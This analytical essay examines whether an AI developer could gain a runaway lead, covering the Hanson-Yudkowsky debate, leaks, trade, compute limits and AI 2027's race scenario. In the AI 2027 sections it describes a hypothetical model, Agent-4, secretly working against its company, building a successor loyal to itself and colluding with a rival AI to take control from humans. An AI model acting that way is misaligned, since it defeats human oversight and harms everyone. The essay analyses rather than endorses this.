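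Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually be able to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, not through war. The company's own AI systems would probably have taken control of the company first. This route might require a much smaller technological lead than a military victory would, but the historical comparison with 30-year leads doesn't show how much smaller.

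## The case that ideas spread fast enough to keep rivals close

### Hanson's argument from shared content

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson thought that AI might transform the economy very fast but that no single project would outgrow the rest. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

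Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned for his team to use its tools to build better ones, but it never became radically more productive and broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

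Engelbart's team is only one case, and its tools couldn't do research themselves. Yudkowsky thought this was the crucial difference. He expected a competitor to gain a much larger advantage if it could quickly use its output to improve itself further.

Hanson also listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Information leaks reduce the gap because competitors copy whoever is doing best, and shared technical standards make it easier to use what leaks. The gap is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. Hanson thought that farming and industry had given their winners a smaller lead than the origin of life did, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

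Hanson distinguished an AI system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small features that developers can add separately). He expected AI systems to improve mostly by accumulating content, and he expected commercial developers to adopt common standards so that they could share it. The whole AI industry might then grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of others".

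A small number of powerful breakthroughs would undermine this argument. Hanson considered twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would make it about a million times more effective, but he estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky estimated that an AI would need to grow by two to six orders of magnitude to get from the critical point in self-improvement to advanced nanotechnology, and he expected further growth after that. Twenty doublings would cover even the top of his range. The two therefore disagreed widely about how many breakthroughs a runaway leader would need, and neither had a good way to measure it.

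### When sharing would fail

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems with different designs would struggle to share what they had learned. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. In 2008, developers could buy databases of raw examples, but they couldn't buy learned content and plug it into a new system. Changes to an AI's own code would be just as hard to transfer to an AI with different code. An AI's improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore mostly stay with that AI.

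He accepted that abstract insights would be easier to trade and that the major ones might be well worth selling. But an AI able to understand such an insight and adapt it to its own design could already do AI research. Sharing could keep AIs level only if many of them reached that stage before any one took off.

Hanson answered that visionaries always try incompatible designs, while commercial developers converge on whatever works. He was largely right, since most leading language models now use some version of the transformer. But he also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and language models have come much closer to that than he expected. They do need enormous amounts of human writing, which fits his broader claim that AI needs a lot of content.

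People still disagree about whether neural networks can share what they have learned. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post that revisits the debate, one reader notes that researchers have combined the abilities of separate models by averaging their weights. Another objects that the models need to share a starting point and early training, which would rule out most pairs of large models. Rival companies that train from scratch wouldn't normally meet this condition, but they could still transfer abilities through distillation.

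Yudkowsky's barrier also matters less for algorithmic insights than for learned content. A researcher who changes jobs can explain a training method to new colleagues without transferring any part of the old employer's model. The new employer's engineers can then do the work needed to adapt the method to their own systems.

Yudkowsky thought AIs could leave humans behind even if they shared algorithmic improvements with one another, because people can't install those improvements in their own brains. Hanson replied that AIs would have reason to preserve the legal institutions that protected humans, since they would need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves. Rapid sharing among developers can prevent one of them from dominating the others, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

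### Why a hoarder might fall behind

Christiano's case against a runaway company relies more on trade than on leaks. In a comment on Kokotajlo's 2019 post, he objected to the hoarding model's assumption that a project can use only public ideas and its own private ones. Real companies use one another's private innovations extensively by buying the products that contain them. A company that refused to trade would lose access to those innovations, and to the chips, energy and other physical inputs it needs.

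Christiano thought AI companies could get away with selling little in 2019 because they had little of value to sell. He expected that once their technology became really useful, a company that sold it would grow much faster than one that used it only in-house. He also doubted that AI progress depends mainly on a few brilliant researchers. If it did, he said, a well-coordinated cartel of those researchers could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

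Another commenter added that if AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the world might spend at least a tenth of its output on AI research. Even Google could hardly fund a competitive project on that scale unless the project quickly made money. Kokotajlo conceded that a secretive company's lead would shrink as the rest of the economy grew faster than the company's backers.

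This argument is strong against a company that sells nothing, but weaker against one that sells access to its AI and keeps its training methods secret. Kokotajlo also pointed out that rivals who share ideas openly help the leader too, unless they can keep those ideas from it.

The incentive to trade may also weaken as the prize grows. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that competitors are more likely to share information when they expect roughly proportional rewards than when they are racing to reach a "Holy Grail" first. A company that believed a few months of secrecy would bring a decisive strategic advantage might give up a lot of revenue to get it.

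Christiano conceded that a major country could pull ahead, which fits his argument about trade. A large country has more of the suppliers and customers it needs within its borders, so it loses less by restricting trade. So his objection to a dominant company doesn't rule out a dominant United States or China. He added that a country's lead would tend to appear "over shorter and shorter timescales" if economic and technological progress accelerated.

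### How publication tightens a race

Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness argues that publication keeps rivals closer together, which could make AI development more dangerous. If the leader publishes its methods or source code, its followers no longer have to discover them, so the leader has less time to spare for safety.

Suppose a safety method would delay the leader's project by three months. A leader six months ahead can use it and still finish first. If publication has cut the lead to one month, a leader that uses the method will lose the race unless the follower accepts a similar delay. Bostrom worries that winning could become incompatible with using any safety method that causes a delay or limits performance.

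He applies this objection only to some kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals seem beneficial to him, but he thinks releasing source code and scientific results, and possibly revealing capabilities, could tighten the race. The distinction is sensible, but many insights would be hard to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and a better product.

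### Harms's criticism of AI 2027

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, objected to AI 2027's use of OpenBrain to stand for all the leading American companies. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in important ways, and are close enough that a single frontrunner three or more months ahead is very unrealistic. He also thought that combining them left out much of the story, because competition between the companies would affect what each of them did.

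AI 2027 forecasts that the gaps between companies will widen as those with the best AI use it to improve their research, but Harms expects "slipstream effects" to persist. In a race, someone close behind the leader faces less air resistance, and Harms thinks the leading AI company similarly helps those behind it, through staff moves, talk at parties, published results and espionage. Harms noted that OpenAI had once been clearly ahead and no longer was.

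OpenAI's loss of its lead shows that a frontrunner can be caught, but not that leaks were responsible. Its rivals also had plenty of money, chips and capable researchers, and could have discovered many of the same ideas independently. Some of the channels Harms lists, such as staff moves and conversations at parties, are also fairly local. They probably do more to keep Californian companies close to one another than to help a Chinese developer keep up.

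Kokotajlo replied that his group's wargames do represent the companies separately. Over the previous six months, he had come to think the race was closer than he had realised, which counted against this part of AI 2027, but he still considered the scenario a reasonable guess. He attributed the close race to OpenAI's faltering, and expected regression to the mean to give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

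Kokotajlo's reply works only if a lead of a couple of months is normal. OpenAI's early lead may have been the exception, in which case regression to the mean would keep the companies close. He also doesn't explain in it why the slipstream would weaken. And a couple of months is still shorter than OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its competitors in the scenario.

### Whether leaks have to speed up too

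When research accelerates, rivals could stay close either because leaks accelerate too or because the rivals automate their own research at about the same time. To compare the two, suppose a leader and a follower have the same chips, and software efficiency normally triples every year. The follower is three months behind, which is a 1.3-fold capability gap, and each of the leader's insights takes three months to leak. Automation then makes each developer's research ten times faster.

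| When the follower automates | How long an insight takes to leak | Resulting time lead | Resulting capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same day as the leader | Nothing leaks any more | 9 days | 1.3 times |
| 3 months after the leader | 3 months | 3 months | 16 times |
| 9 days after the leader | 9 days | 9 days | 1.3 times |

If both developers automate at the same time, the capability gap between them stays constant, even without leaks. Faster leaks have the same effect because they quickly give the follower what it needs to automate. But if leaks stay at their old pace and the follower automates three months late, the gap grows to a factor of 16. The example assumes that both developers find the same ideas in the same order. If they find different ones, even slow leaks would add to the follower's own discoveries and narrow the gap.

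A follower three months behind the leader could automate on the same day if it could buy access to the leader's best AI. Trade can therefore keep rivals close as long as the leader keeps selling its best systems, even if its training methods never leak.

Companies that start closer together depend less on leaks to stay close. If the follower is two weeks behind and automates two weeks later, a tenfold acceleration leaves a gap of 1.5 times without any leaks. With Kokotajlo's lead of a couple of months, the gap is about 6 times. Harms's position can therefore still hold under a tenfold acceleration even if leaks stop, but only if the companies are nearly level when the acceleration begins.

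With a hundredfold acceleration, a two-week delay would let the leader improve its algorithms by a factor of 68, equivalent to about six halvings of training cost. AI 2027 guesses that five to ten halvings might remain, so the leader could make most of the remaining progress before its rival automated. To keep the gap to a factor of 1.3, the follower would have to automate within about a day of the leader or receive its insights that quickly. Neither seems likely if a new model takes weeks to train, although that delay would slow the leader down too.

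## AI 2027: a steady lag, one theft and a narrow race

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the race between OpenBrain and DeepCent stays close despite a roughly hundredfold acceleration, which could separate a leader from its rivals within weeks. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026, steals one model in February 2027, and trails by two or three months for most of the rest of that year. OpenBrain's American competitors start three to nine months behind and never catch up.

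### DeepCent before the theft

In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Several public models, one of them with open weights, now match or beat Agent-0, the best model OpenBrain had released by late 2025. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, which it has already been using for its own research and which competitors have not matched.

One real comparison supports the six-month figure for DeepCent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had a comparable model a few months before it launched o1. That makes six months plausible, but one pair of models isn't enough to tell whether such a gap is typical.

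Chinese intelligence has had access to OpenBrain for years, and throughout this period it keeps up with the company's algorithmic secrets and occasionally steals code. From mid-2026 the Chinese companies also share their insights with each other, and by the end of the year they are sharing model weights and dividing tasks between their datacentres. China still falls behind on algorithms because its researchers have weaker AI to help them.

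The six-month lag therefore includes the effect of leaks. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't estimate how far behind DeepCent would be without the leaks, so readers can't infer from the scenario what better secrecy at OpenBrain would have achieved.

DeepCent is also short of chips. China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and the group of companies DeepCent leads uses almost half of that.

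### What the theft changes

Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so they pass up Agent-1 and wait for a better model. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, compared with double for the latest Agent-1. A month later, attackers with an insider's administrator access copy Agent-2's weights in pieces of about 100 gigabytes from 25 servers, taking less than two hours.

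For a short time both projects have the same model, Agent-2. DeepCent first has to get it running efficiently on a mixture of older and less compatible chips, and Agent-2 is good at this engineering. Within a month or so, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the American companies use theirs. By then OpenBrain has used its own copies of Agent-2 to make the breakthroughs behind Agent-3, its first superhuman coder.

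Dean lists progress multipliers for both projects. The last column of this table compares them with the multipliers that the scenario and its supplements give for OpenBrain at other dates.

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | When OpenBrain was at DeepCent's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | June 2027 |
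| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | Around November 2027 |

By this measure, the theft cuts DeepCent's lag from most of a year to about a month. The lag then grows to two months by August, matching the scenario's text.

The theft speeds DeepCent up considerably. Its multiplier in August is 10, but if it had stayed six months behind, it would have been about 3, the level OpenBrain reached with Agent-2 at the start of the year. The stolen weights alone can't explain all of the increase, because Agent-2 could only triple the pace of research when China took it. DeepCent has since trained the model further, and one remaining spy has passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The story doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the spy.

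In August 2027, DeepCent has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, OpenBrain has 20 percent and all American companies together have 70 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say DeepCent is progressing at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. A rough calculation with their multipliers supports the lag they give. If DeepCent drew level in February and then moved at half OpenBrain's pace, it would be about a month and a half behind in August.

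The figures for the end of the year fit less well. In the text, DeepCent is three months behind in November, but Dean's multipliers imply a lag of little more than a month in December. The multipliers leave out DeepCent's disadvantage in chips, which may explain part of the difference.

The lag of OpenBrain's American rivals is harder to explain. Together they have about five times DeepCent's computing power, and their staff share houses and go to parties with OpenBrain's. Yet in July 2027 they release models that only approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Their unreleased models may be better, but the companies ask the government to slow OpenBrain down because they can't compete. Ideas passed on by one spy help DeepCent stay close, yet any spread of ideas between the companies in San Francisco has no visible effect. Harms objected to this part of the story.

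### Why China steals only once

After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres. Agent-3 is about 10 terabytes, so another theft like the first would take more than three months. China could mount a much bigger operation, with $1 billion and 1,000 specialists, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice the preparations.

Three months is too slow for DeepCent, which is only two months behind and would probably have built something better itself by the time the last piece arrived. One of the scenario's authors later gave a similar reason, and added that OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make a second theft much harder. But the author also called the decision a toss-up, and thought it very plausible that China would steal Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well.

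A second theft would become easier if models got smaller. Dean expects the leading model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April 2027 to 5 terabytes in December, as more efficient algorithms reduce the size required. Copying it over the same connections would then take half as long.

The scenario has only one theft partly because OpenBrain notices it. Dean asked ten participants in a security workshop how likely the American government would be to learn within a month that a foreign state had stolen model weights in 2027, and they put the chance at 47 percent. Dean raised this estimate slightly. In the story, an AI monitoring OpenBrain's network spots the transfer the same morning. If nobody had noticed, OpenBrain would have had less reason to close its connections, and China might have been able to steal Agent-3 the same way.

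### How much research the lag contains

At a multiplier of ten, two months of OpenBrain's research equal twenty months at the old pace. The gap between the projects is somewhat smaller if OpenBrain's multiplier was still rising during those two months, because its progress was slower at the start.

The table below gives both figures. The last column assumes that OpenBrain's multiplier rose at a constant percentage rate between published values. The November figure of 250 comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that estimates how quickly AI would advance beyond a superhuman coder.

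| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | Lag times current multiplier | Progress OpenBrain made during the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | 1.5 | 9 months | About 9 months |
| June 2027 | 2 months | 10 | 20 months | 14 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| October 2027 | 2 months | 70 | 11.7 years | 8 years |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | 250 | 62 years | 20 years |

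In mid-2026, DeepCent is behind by nine months of ordinary research. The theft cuts its time lag by two-thirds, but by June 2027 the research gap is larger than it was before the theft. Between August and October, the time lag stays at two months while the research gap triples.

These totals are close to estimates that Kokotajlo and Lifland made by a different method, asking how long human researchers would need to move from one milestone to the next without AI help or extra chips. Their central estimate was four years from a superhuman coder to an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, unless the first superhuman coder could already do that job. They estimated another 19 years to reach an AI that is vastly better than any human researcher. In the scenario, OpenBrain takes the first step between March and August 2027 and the second between August and November. The multipliers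 in the table imply 4.3 and 20 years of progress over those periods.

A three-month lag in November therefore puts DeepCent a milestone behind. Its AI is about as good as the best human researchers, while OpenBrain's is far better. But the size of that gap is extremely uncertain, because the 19-year estimate has an 80 percent interval of 2.3 to 380 years.

Nor would each of these years triple software efficiency, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect human researchers to face diminishing returns.

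### How the lag shapes the two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The main argument for carrying on is that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to continue and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

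In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. The lead now seems long enough to make a deal unnecessary, although in October it seemed too short to risk on a pause.

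The lead never gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage. DeepCent's AI is mildly superhuman by early 2028, so Agent-5 has a rival worth bargaining with. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against humans. They encourage both countries to build up their armed forces, then arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI serves its predecessors' interests and kills almost everyone in 2030. The short lag determines which AIs share control, but humans lose control because neither country's AI is loyal to them.

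In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to work on safety. It shuts down Agent-4, which had a multiplier of 70, and trains Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read but whose multiplier is only 20. By December DeepCent has caught up. In January 2028 OpenBrain's next model, Safer-2, roughly matches the Agent-4 of October. OpenBrain has taken about three months to return to its October level, slightly longer than its lead over DeepCent had been.

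OpenBrain then regains the lead through computing power. The President uses emergency economic powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five closest American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February. By then OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150.

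China ends up with a misaligned AI in this ending too, partly because DeepCent believes it cannot slow down without falling further behind. That AI makes a secret deal with OpenBrain's aligned model and betrays the Chinese government. The United States eventually dominates a world government, so this is the ending in which a leader gets something like a decisive strategic advantage. By then the United States has lost its original lead in algorithms, but it has five times its rival's chips and an AI that obeys it.

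### If DeepCent were level, or a year behind

If DeepCent had not lagged behind OpenBrain, the slowdown would have been much harder to choose. OpenBrain would have been about three months behind DeepCent by the time Safer-2 was ready, when each month produced years' worth of ordinary research. The President could still have given OpenBrain more chips, but it would have had to catch up with a rival whose AI was already better at research.

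A level race would also have removed the main American objection to a deal in November. Neither country could have claimed to be winning, and both would have had reason to fear the next few weeks. But it might have led to violence instead, because it would have given the White House a reason to use its plans from August. In that month it has plans to hand competitors' datacentres to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger, and it asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese datacentres.

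A lag of a year would have given the committee far more time. In October 2027 DeepCent would have been at the level OpenBrain had reached in October 2026, with a multiplier just below 2. OpenBrain could have spent three months on safer models and still been about nine months ahead of China. Its closest rivals would have been American companies, which the President could merge into OpenBrain by the same means as in the slowdown ending.

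The longer lag would also have changed the race ending. DeepCent would have had no superhuman AI in early 2028, so Agent-5 would have had no equal to negotiate with and no need for a jointly designed successor. The United States might have had a decisive strategic advantage for a while, at least nominally. But Agent-5 would still have been disloyal, and a longer lead would have helped only if the committee had used it to investigate Agent-4.

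China's reaction could have cancelled some of the benefit. In the slowdown ending, its leaders consider war because they fear that the United States will build an insurmountable lead. They could have considered it months earlier if DeepCent had been a year behind.

### What the authors modelled and what they chose

AI 2027 uses a simulation to date OpenBrain's milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, combined their estimates of how long the research would take humans alone with estimates of how much AI would speed it up, and ran the simulation many times. The inputs are largely judgements, but a reader can see how changing them would change the dates.

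DeepCent's lag has no comparable model behind it. The six-month lag before the theft is an estimate, and Dean lists DeepCent's multipliers without deriving them. Kokotajlo and colleagues introduce the three-to-nine-month range for OpenBrain's other competitors with "We imagine". These numbers may be reasonable, but without such a model, nobody can change the rate at which ideas leak and see how the lag changes.

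The theft is partly an estimate and partly a choice. At another workshop, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a foreign state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. Dean also expected OpenBrain's security to be too weak to stop a determined state in early 2027. These views support the idea that a theft will happen, but they give little reason to expect China to take Agent-2 in February rather than Agent-3 two months later, and no reason to expect one successful theft rather than three.

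Dean estimated that American cyberattacks would slow DeepCent by 10 percent in August 2027 and 40 percent in December, while Chinese attacks would slow OpenBrain by 3 and 5 percent in the same months. One author later said the group had been very unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, and that if attackers had it, events could go quite differently because both projects would lose time.

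Kokotajlo and colleagues had the most freedom in writing the endings. The web version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explains that they wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular result, and then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In an appendix, they describe the slowdown ending as the course of events they thought most likely to keep humans in control from that point on. The merger of the American companies is therefore part of a story written to reach a chosen outcome, and its success isn't independent evidence that computing power can replace a lost lead in ideas.

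### Exercises that begin after the theft

*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies, governments and other actors and decide what each does next. The AI Futures Project reports on its *About Us* page that it has run more than 30 in all, with participants who included congressional staff and researchers from leading AI companies. Each exercise takes about four hours and has 8 to 14 players.

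The standard exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen its weights. Because both sides start with the superhuman coder, the race is closer than in the scenario, where China steals Agent-2 a month before OpenBrain builds its superhuman coder.

The AI Futures Project starts its runs in April 2027 because it considers that the last point in its story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. It thinks no AI company is likely to become secure enough soon to prevent theft by China, and that the race is getting tighter. Most runs end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate into a world war.

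These runs can show how people might behave in a close race but not whether the race would be close, because every group starts after the theft. They don't test what would have happened if China had failed, or if ideas had leaked faster or more slowly before April. The variety of results suggests that many outcomes are still possible when the lag is small.

### What the authors have revised

Most of the published corrections concern dates and confidence. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project explained in a note added to the scenario that the authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that can do practically any mental work, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A month later, the project replaced the original takeoff model with the AI Futures Model, and Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that their earlier forecast relied substantially on intuition.

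If a superhuman coder arrived after March 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues would also expect the following milestones to take longer, because slow progress toward the first would suggest that the others are difficult too. A two-month lag would then cover a smaller part of takeoff. When OpenBrain reached a milestone, DeepCent might already be partway to it from the previous one, instead of a whole milestone behind.

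Kokotajlo later came to think that the leading American companies are closer together than the scenario shows. If so, October's decision would be harder, because the committee might have to worry about an American project less than two months behind as well as the Chinese one two months behind.

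## The case that computing power limits what leaked ideas are worth

A follower could learn everything the leader knows and still trail, because it also needs chips to train models with the leader's methods, test ideas and run the finished models. In AI 2027, a shortage of chips is the main reason DeepCent falls behind again after it steals Agent-2.

### The access effect and the performance effect

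Better algorithms make any given model cheaper to train, which may help poorer developers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this is only one of the effects. They define compute efficiency as the AI performance a developer gets per dollar spent on computing power for training, so it rises when algorithms improve and when chips get cheaper. Training a model to classify images from a standard test set with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

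When compute efficiency rises, more developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and any given budget buys a better model (the performance effect). Because this includes the largest budget, the richest developer moves ahead while others reach its old level. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced the two effects and applied them to training data.

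The basic version of the argument assumes that every developer gets every efficiency improvement, which amounts to perfect leakage. It also assumes that budgets stay constant and that developers use only models they trained themselves. When Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions, the leader's advantage grows if its budget rises faster than others' or if it keeps its methods secret, and shrinks if others can pay to use its models, download their weights or steal them.

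Pilz and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these effects are. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some evidence from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper uses a statistical model to divide scores on a broad benchmark among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods and features of the individual model. Training compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance in the first year of the data and 88 percent in the last period. Over that time, the top model's training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared progress was worth a factor of only 7.5.

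Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to computing power. However, their data end in March 2025, and they calculate training compute from a model's size and the amount of training text, which leaves out much of the reinforcement learning behind newer models.

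### All of the ideas and a fifth of the chips

Suppose a follower learns every idea as soon as the leader does, but always has a fifth of the leader's computing power. If the ideas work equally well for both, the capability gap is always a factor of five. The time lead depends on how fast effective compute grows. If the leader and the follower each increase their computing power fivefold a year, and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The follower's lag is the time this growth takes to cover a factor of five:

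lag = ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months

A follower with half the leader's computing power would be three months behind, and one with a tenth would be ten months behind. The assumed growth in computing power is slightly high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate of 4.1 times a year, which would lengthen the seven-month lag to nearly eight.

The lag stays constant only if the follower can keep buying chips as fast as the leader does. If the follower's computing power stopped growing, it would need about a year and a half to reach the leader's current level through better algorithms alone. The capability gap would also grow fivefold every year.

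### Methods that work better at large scale

The seven-month figure assumes that a leaked method improves the follower's models as much as the leader's. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues call an advance compute-dependent if it brings large benefits with a lot of computing power but helps little, or even does harm, with less. A compute-independent advance helps about equally at every scale. To compare advances, they estimate how many times more computing power a developer would need to get the same result without each one.

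For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT trained very small language models, with at most 29 million parameters. They changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power the model needed to predict text equally well. Most changes reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7.

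Gundlach's team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. If the trend continues, the transformer would be about 77 times as efficient with 2017 training budgets, and even an early style of transformer would be 352 times as efficient with 2023 budgets.

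A better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, and this gain also depends on scale. The remaining improvements counted contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360, most of it from the two scale-dependent changes. For a developer with a very small training budget, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

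These totals depend on extending the trends to budgets about 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. Changing the difference between the two trends' slopes by 25 percent gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the main conclusion is more certain than the totals. The experiments also didn't test better training data or reinforcement learning.

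Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two methods they had classified as compute-dependent made the smaller model less efficient, at 0.52 and 0.67 times the baseline, but almost matched the baseline in the larger model, at 0.96 and 0.93. However, the combined gain from three supposedly compute-independent methods also fell, from 3.5 times in the smaller model to 1.8 times in the larger. Two small models are too few to show how any of these methods would behave in frontier models.

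Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, estimates in the Epoch AI article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain from algorithms. That figure relies on published results for the transformer and its descendants, because none of the compute-dependent methods in the team's experiments beat the baseline.

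### How scale-dependence changes the lag

If a leaked method followed the transformer's pattern in Gundlach's experiments, a developer with a fifth of the leader's computing power would get a gain about 1.9 times smaller than the leader's. Matching the leader with the old method would then take 9.3 times as much computing power as matching the follower, instead of the 5 times it would take if both gained equally. If effective compute measured this way grew fifteenfold a year, the follower would be ten months behind instead of seven.

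Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results to estimate that algorithms improve roughly half as fast when computing power is fixed. In the example, new methods would multiply efficiency by about 1.7 a year instead of 3, and the rest of the measured gain would come from applying existing methods with more chips. The follower would lag by nine months. If new methods brought no gain without more chips, the follower would have to wait a year for its own computing power to grow fivefold.

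Forethought suspects that the dependence on scale is stronger than Gundlach's team assumed. The team counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text, as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies that estimated gains of 7 and 20 times, both increasing with scale. For reinforcement learning, it finds suggestive but inconclusive evidence of scale-dependence.

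### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model under American export controls on advanced chips. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from this that DeepSeek's methods were about 11 times as efficient as Meta's, and conclude that export controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the frontier.

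Josephson accepts that algorithms can make up for some missing hardware, but points out that DeepSeek's most valuable methods, including mixture-of-experts, work best at large scale. He therefore expects export controls to slow a follower by making such methods harder to discover and test. Both readings are plausible because DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the richest American companies but far more than a small laboratory.

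The 11-fold estimate is rough because it compares hours on different chips and leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. It also uses Meta as the baseline, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek's methods compared with the best ones that American companies kept private.

### Whether a follower can test what it learns

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments. A developer with few chips has an additional problem if the best methods look useless in small tests. Forethought argues that large experiments make such methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a bad version at today's scale would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. Independent discovery should therefore be easier for a rival with many chips than for one with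 few.

Leaks can spare the follower much of this testing. An employee who moves from the leader to the follower may know which methods worked in large training runs and which failed. A shortage of chips for experiments should therefore slow a follower's own discoveries more than its use of leaked ones.

Many discoveries also seem to need little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found half of them with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But he did not weight the innovations by importance, and if a few scale-dependent changes produce most of the gain, the half that needed little computing power may not be worth much.

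Davidson has argued that researchers can predict from small experiments what will work at large scale. He notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A follower with a fifth of the leader's chips could easily run such experiments, so their size mainly limits developers with far fewer chips.

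### When fewer chips are enough

If an idea halves the computing power everyone needs for training, a leader with five times as much computing power as a follower keeps that advantage. But the follower may not need to match the leader. If a certain amount of effective compute is enough to automate AI research, every idea that saves computing power brings the follower closer to that threshold, even if the leader has already passed it.

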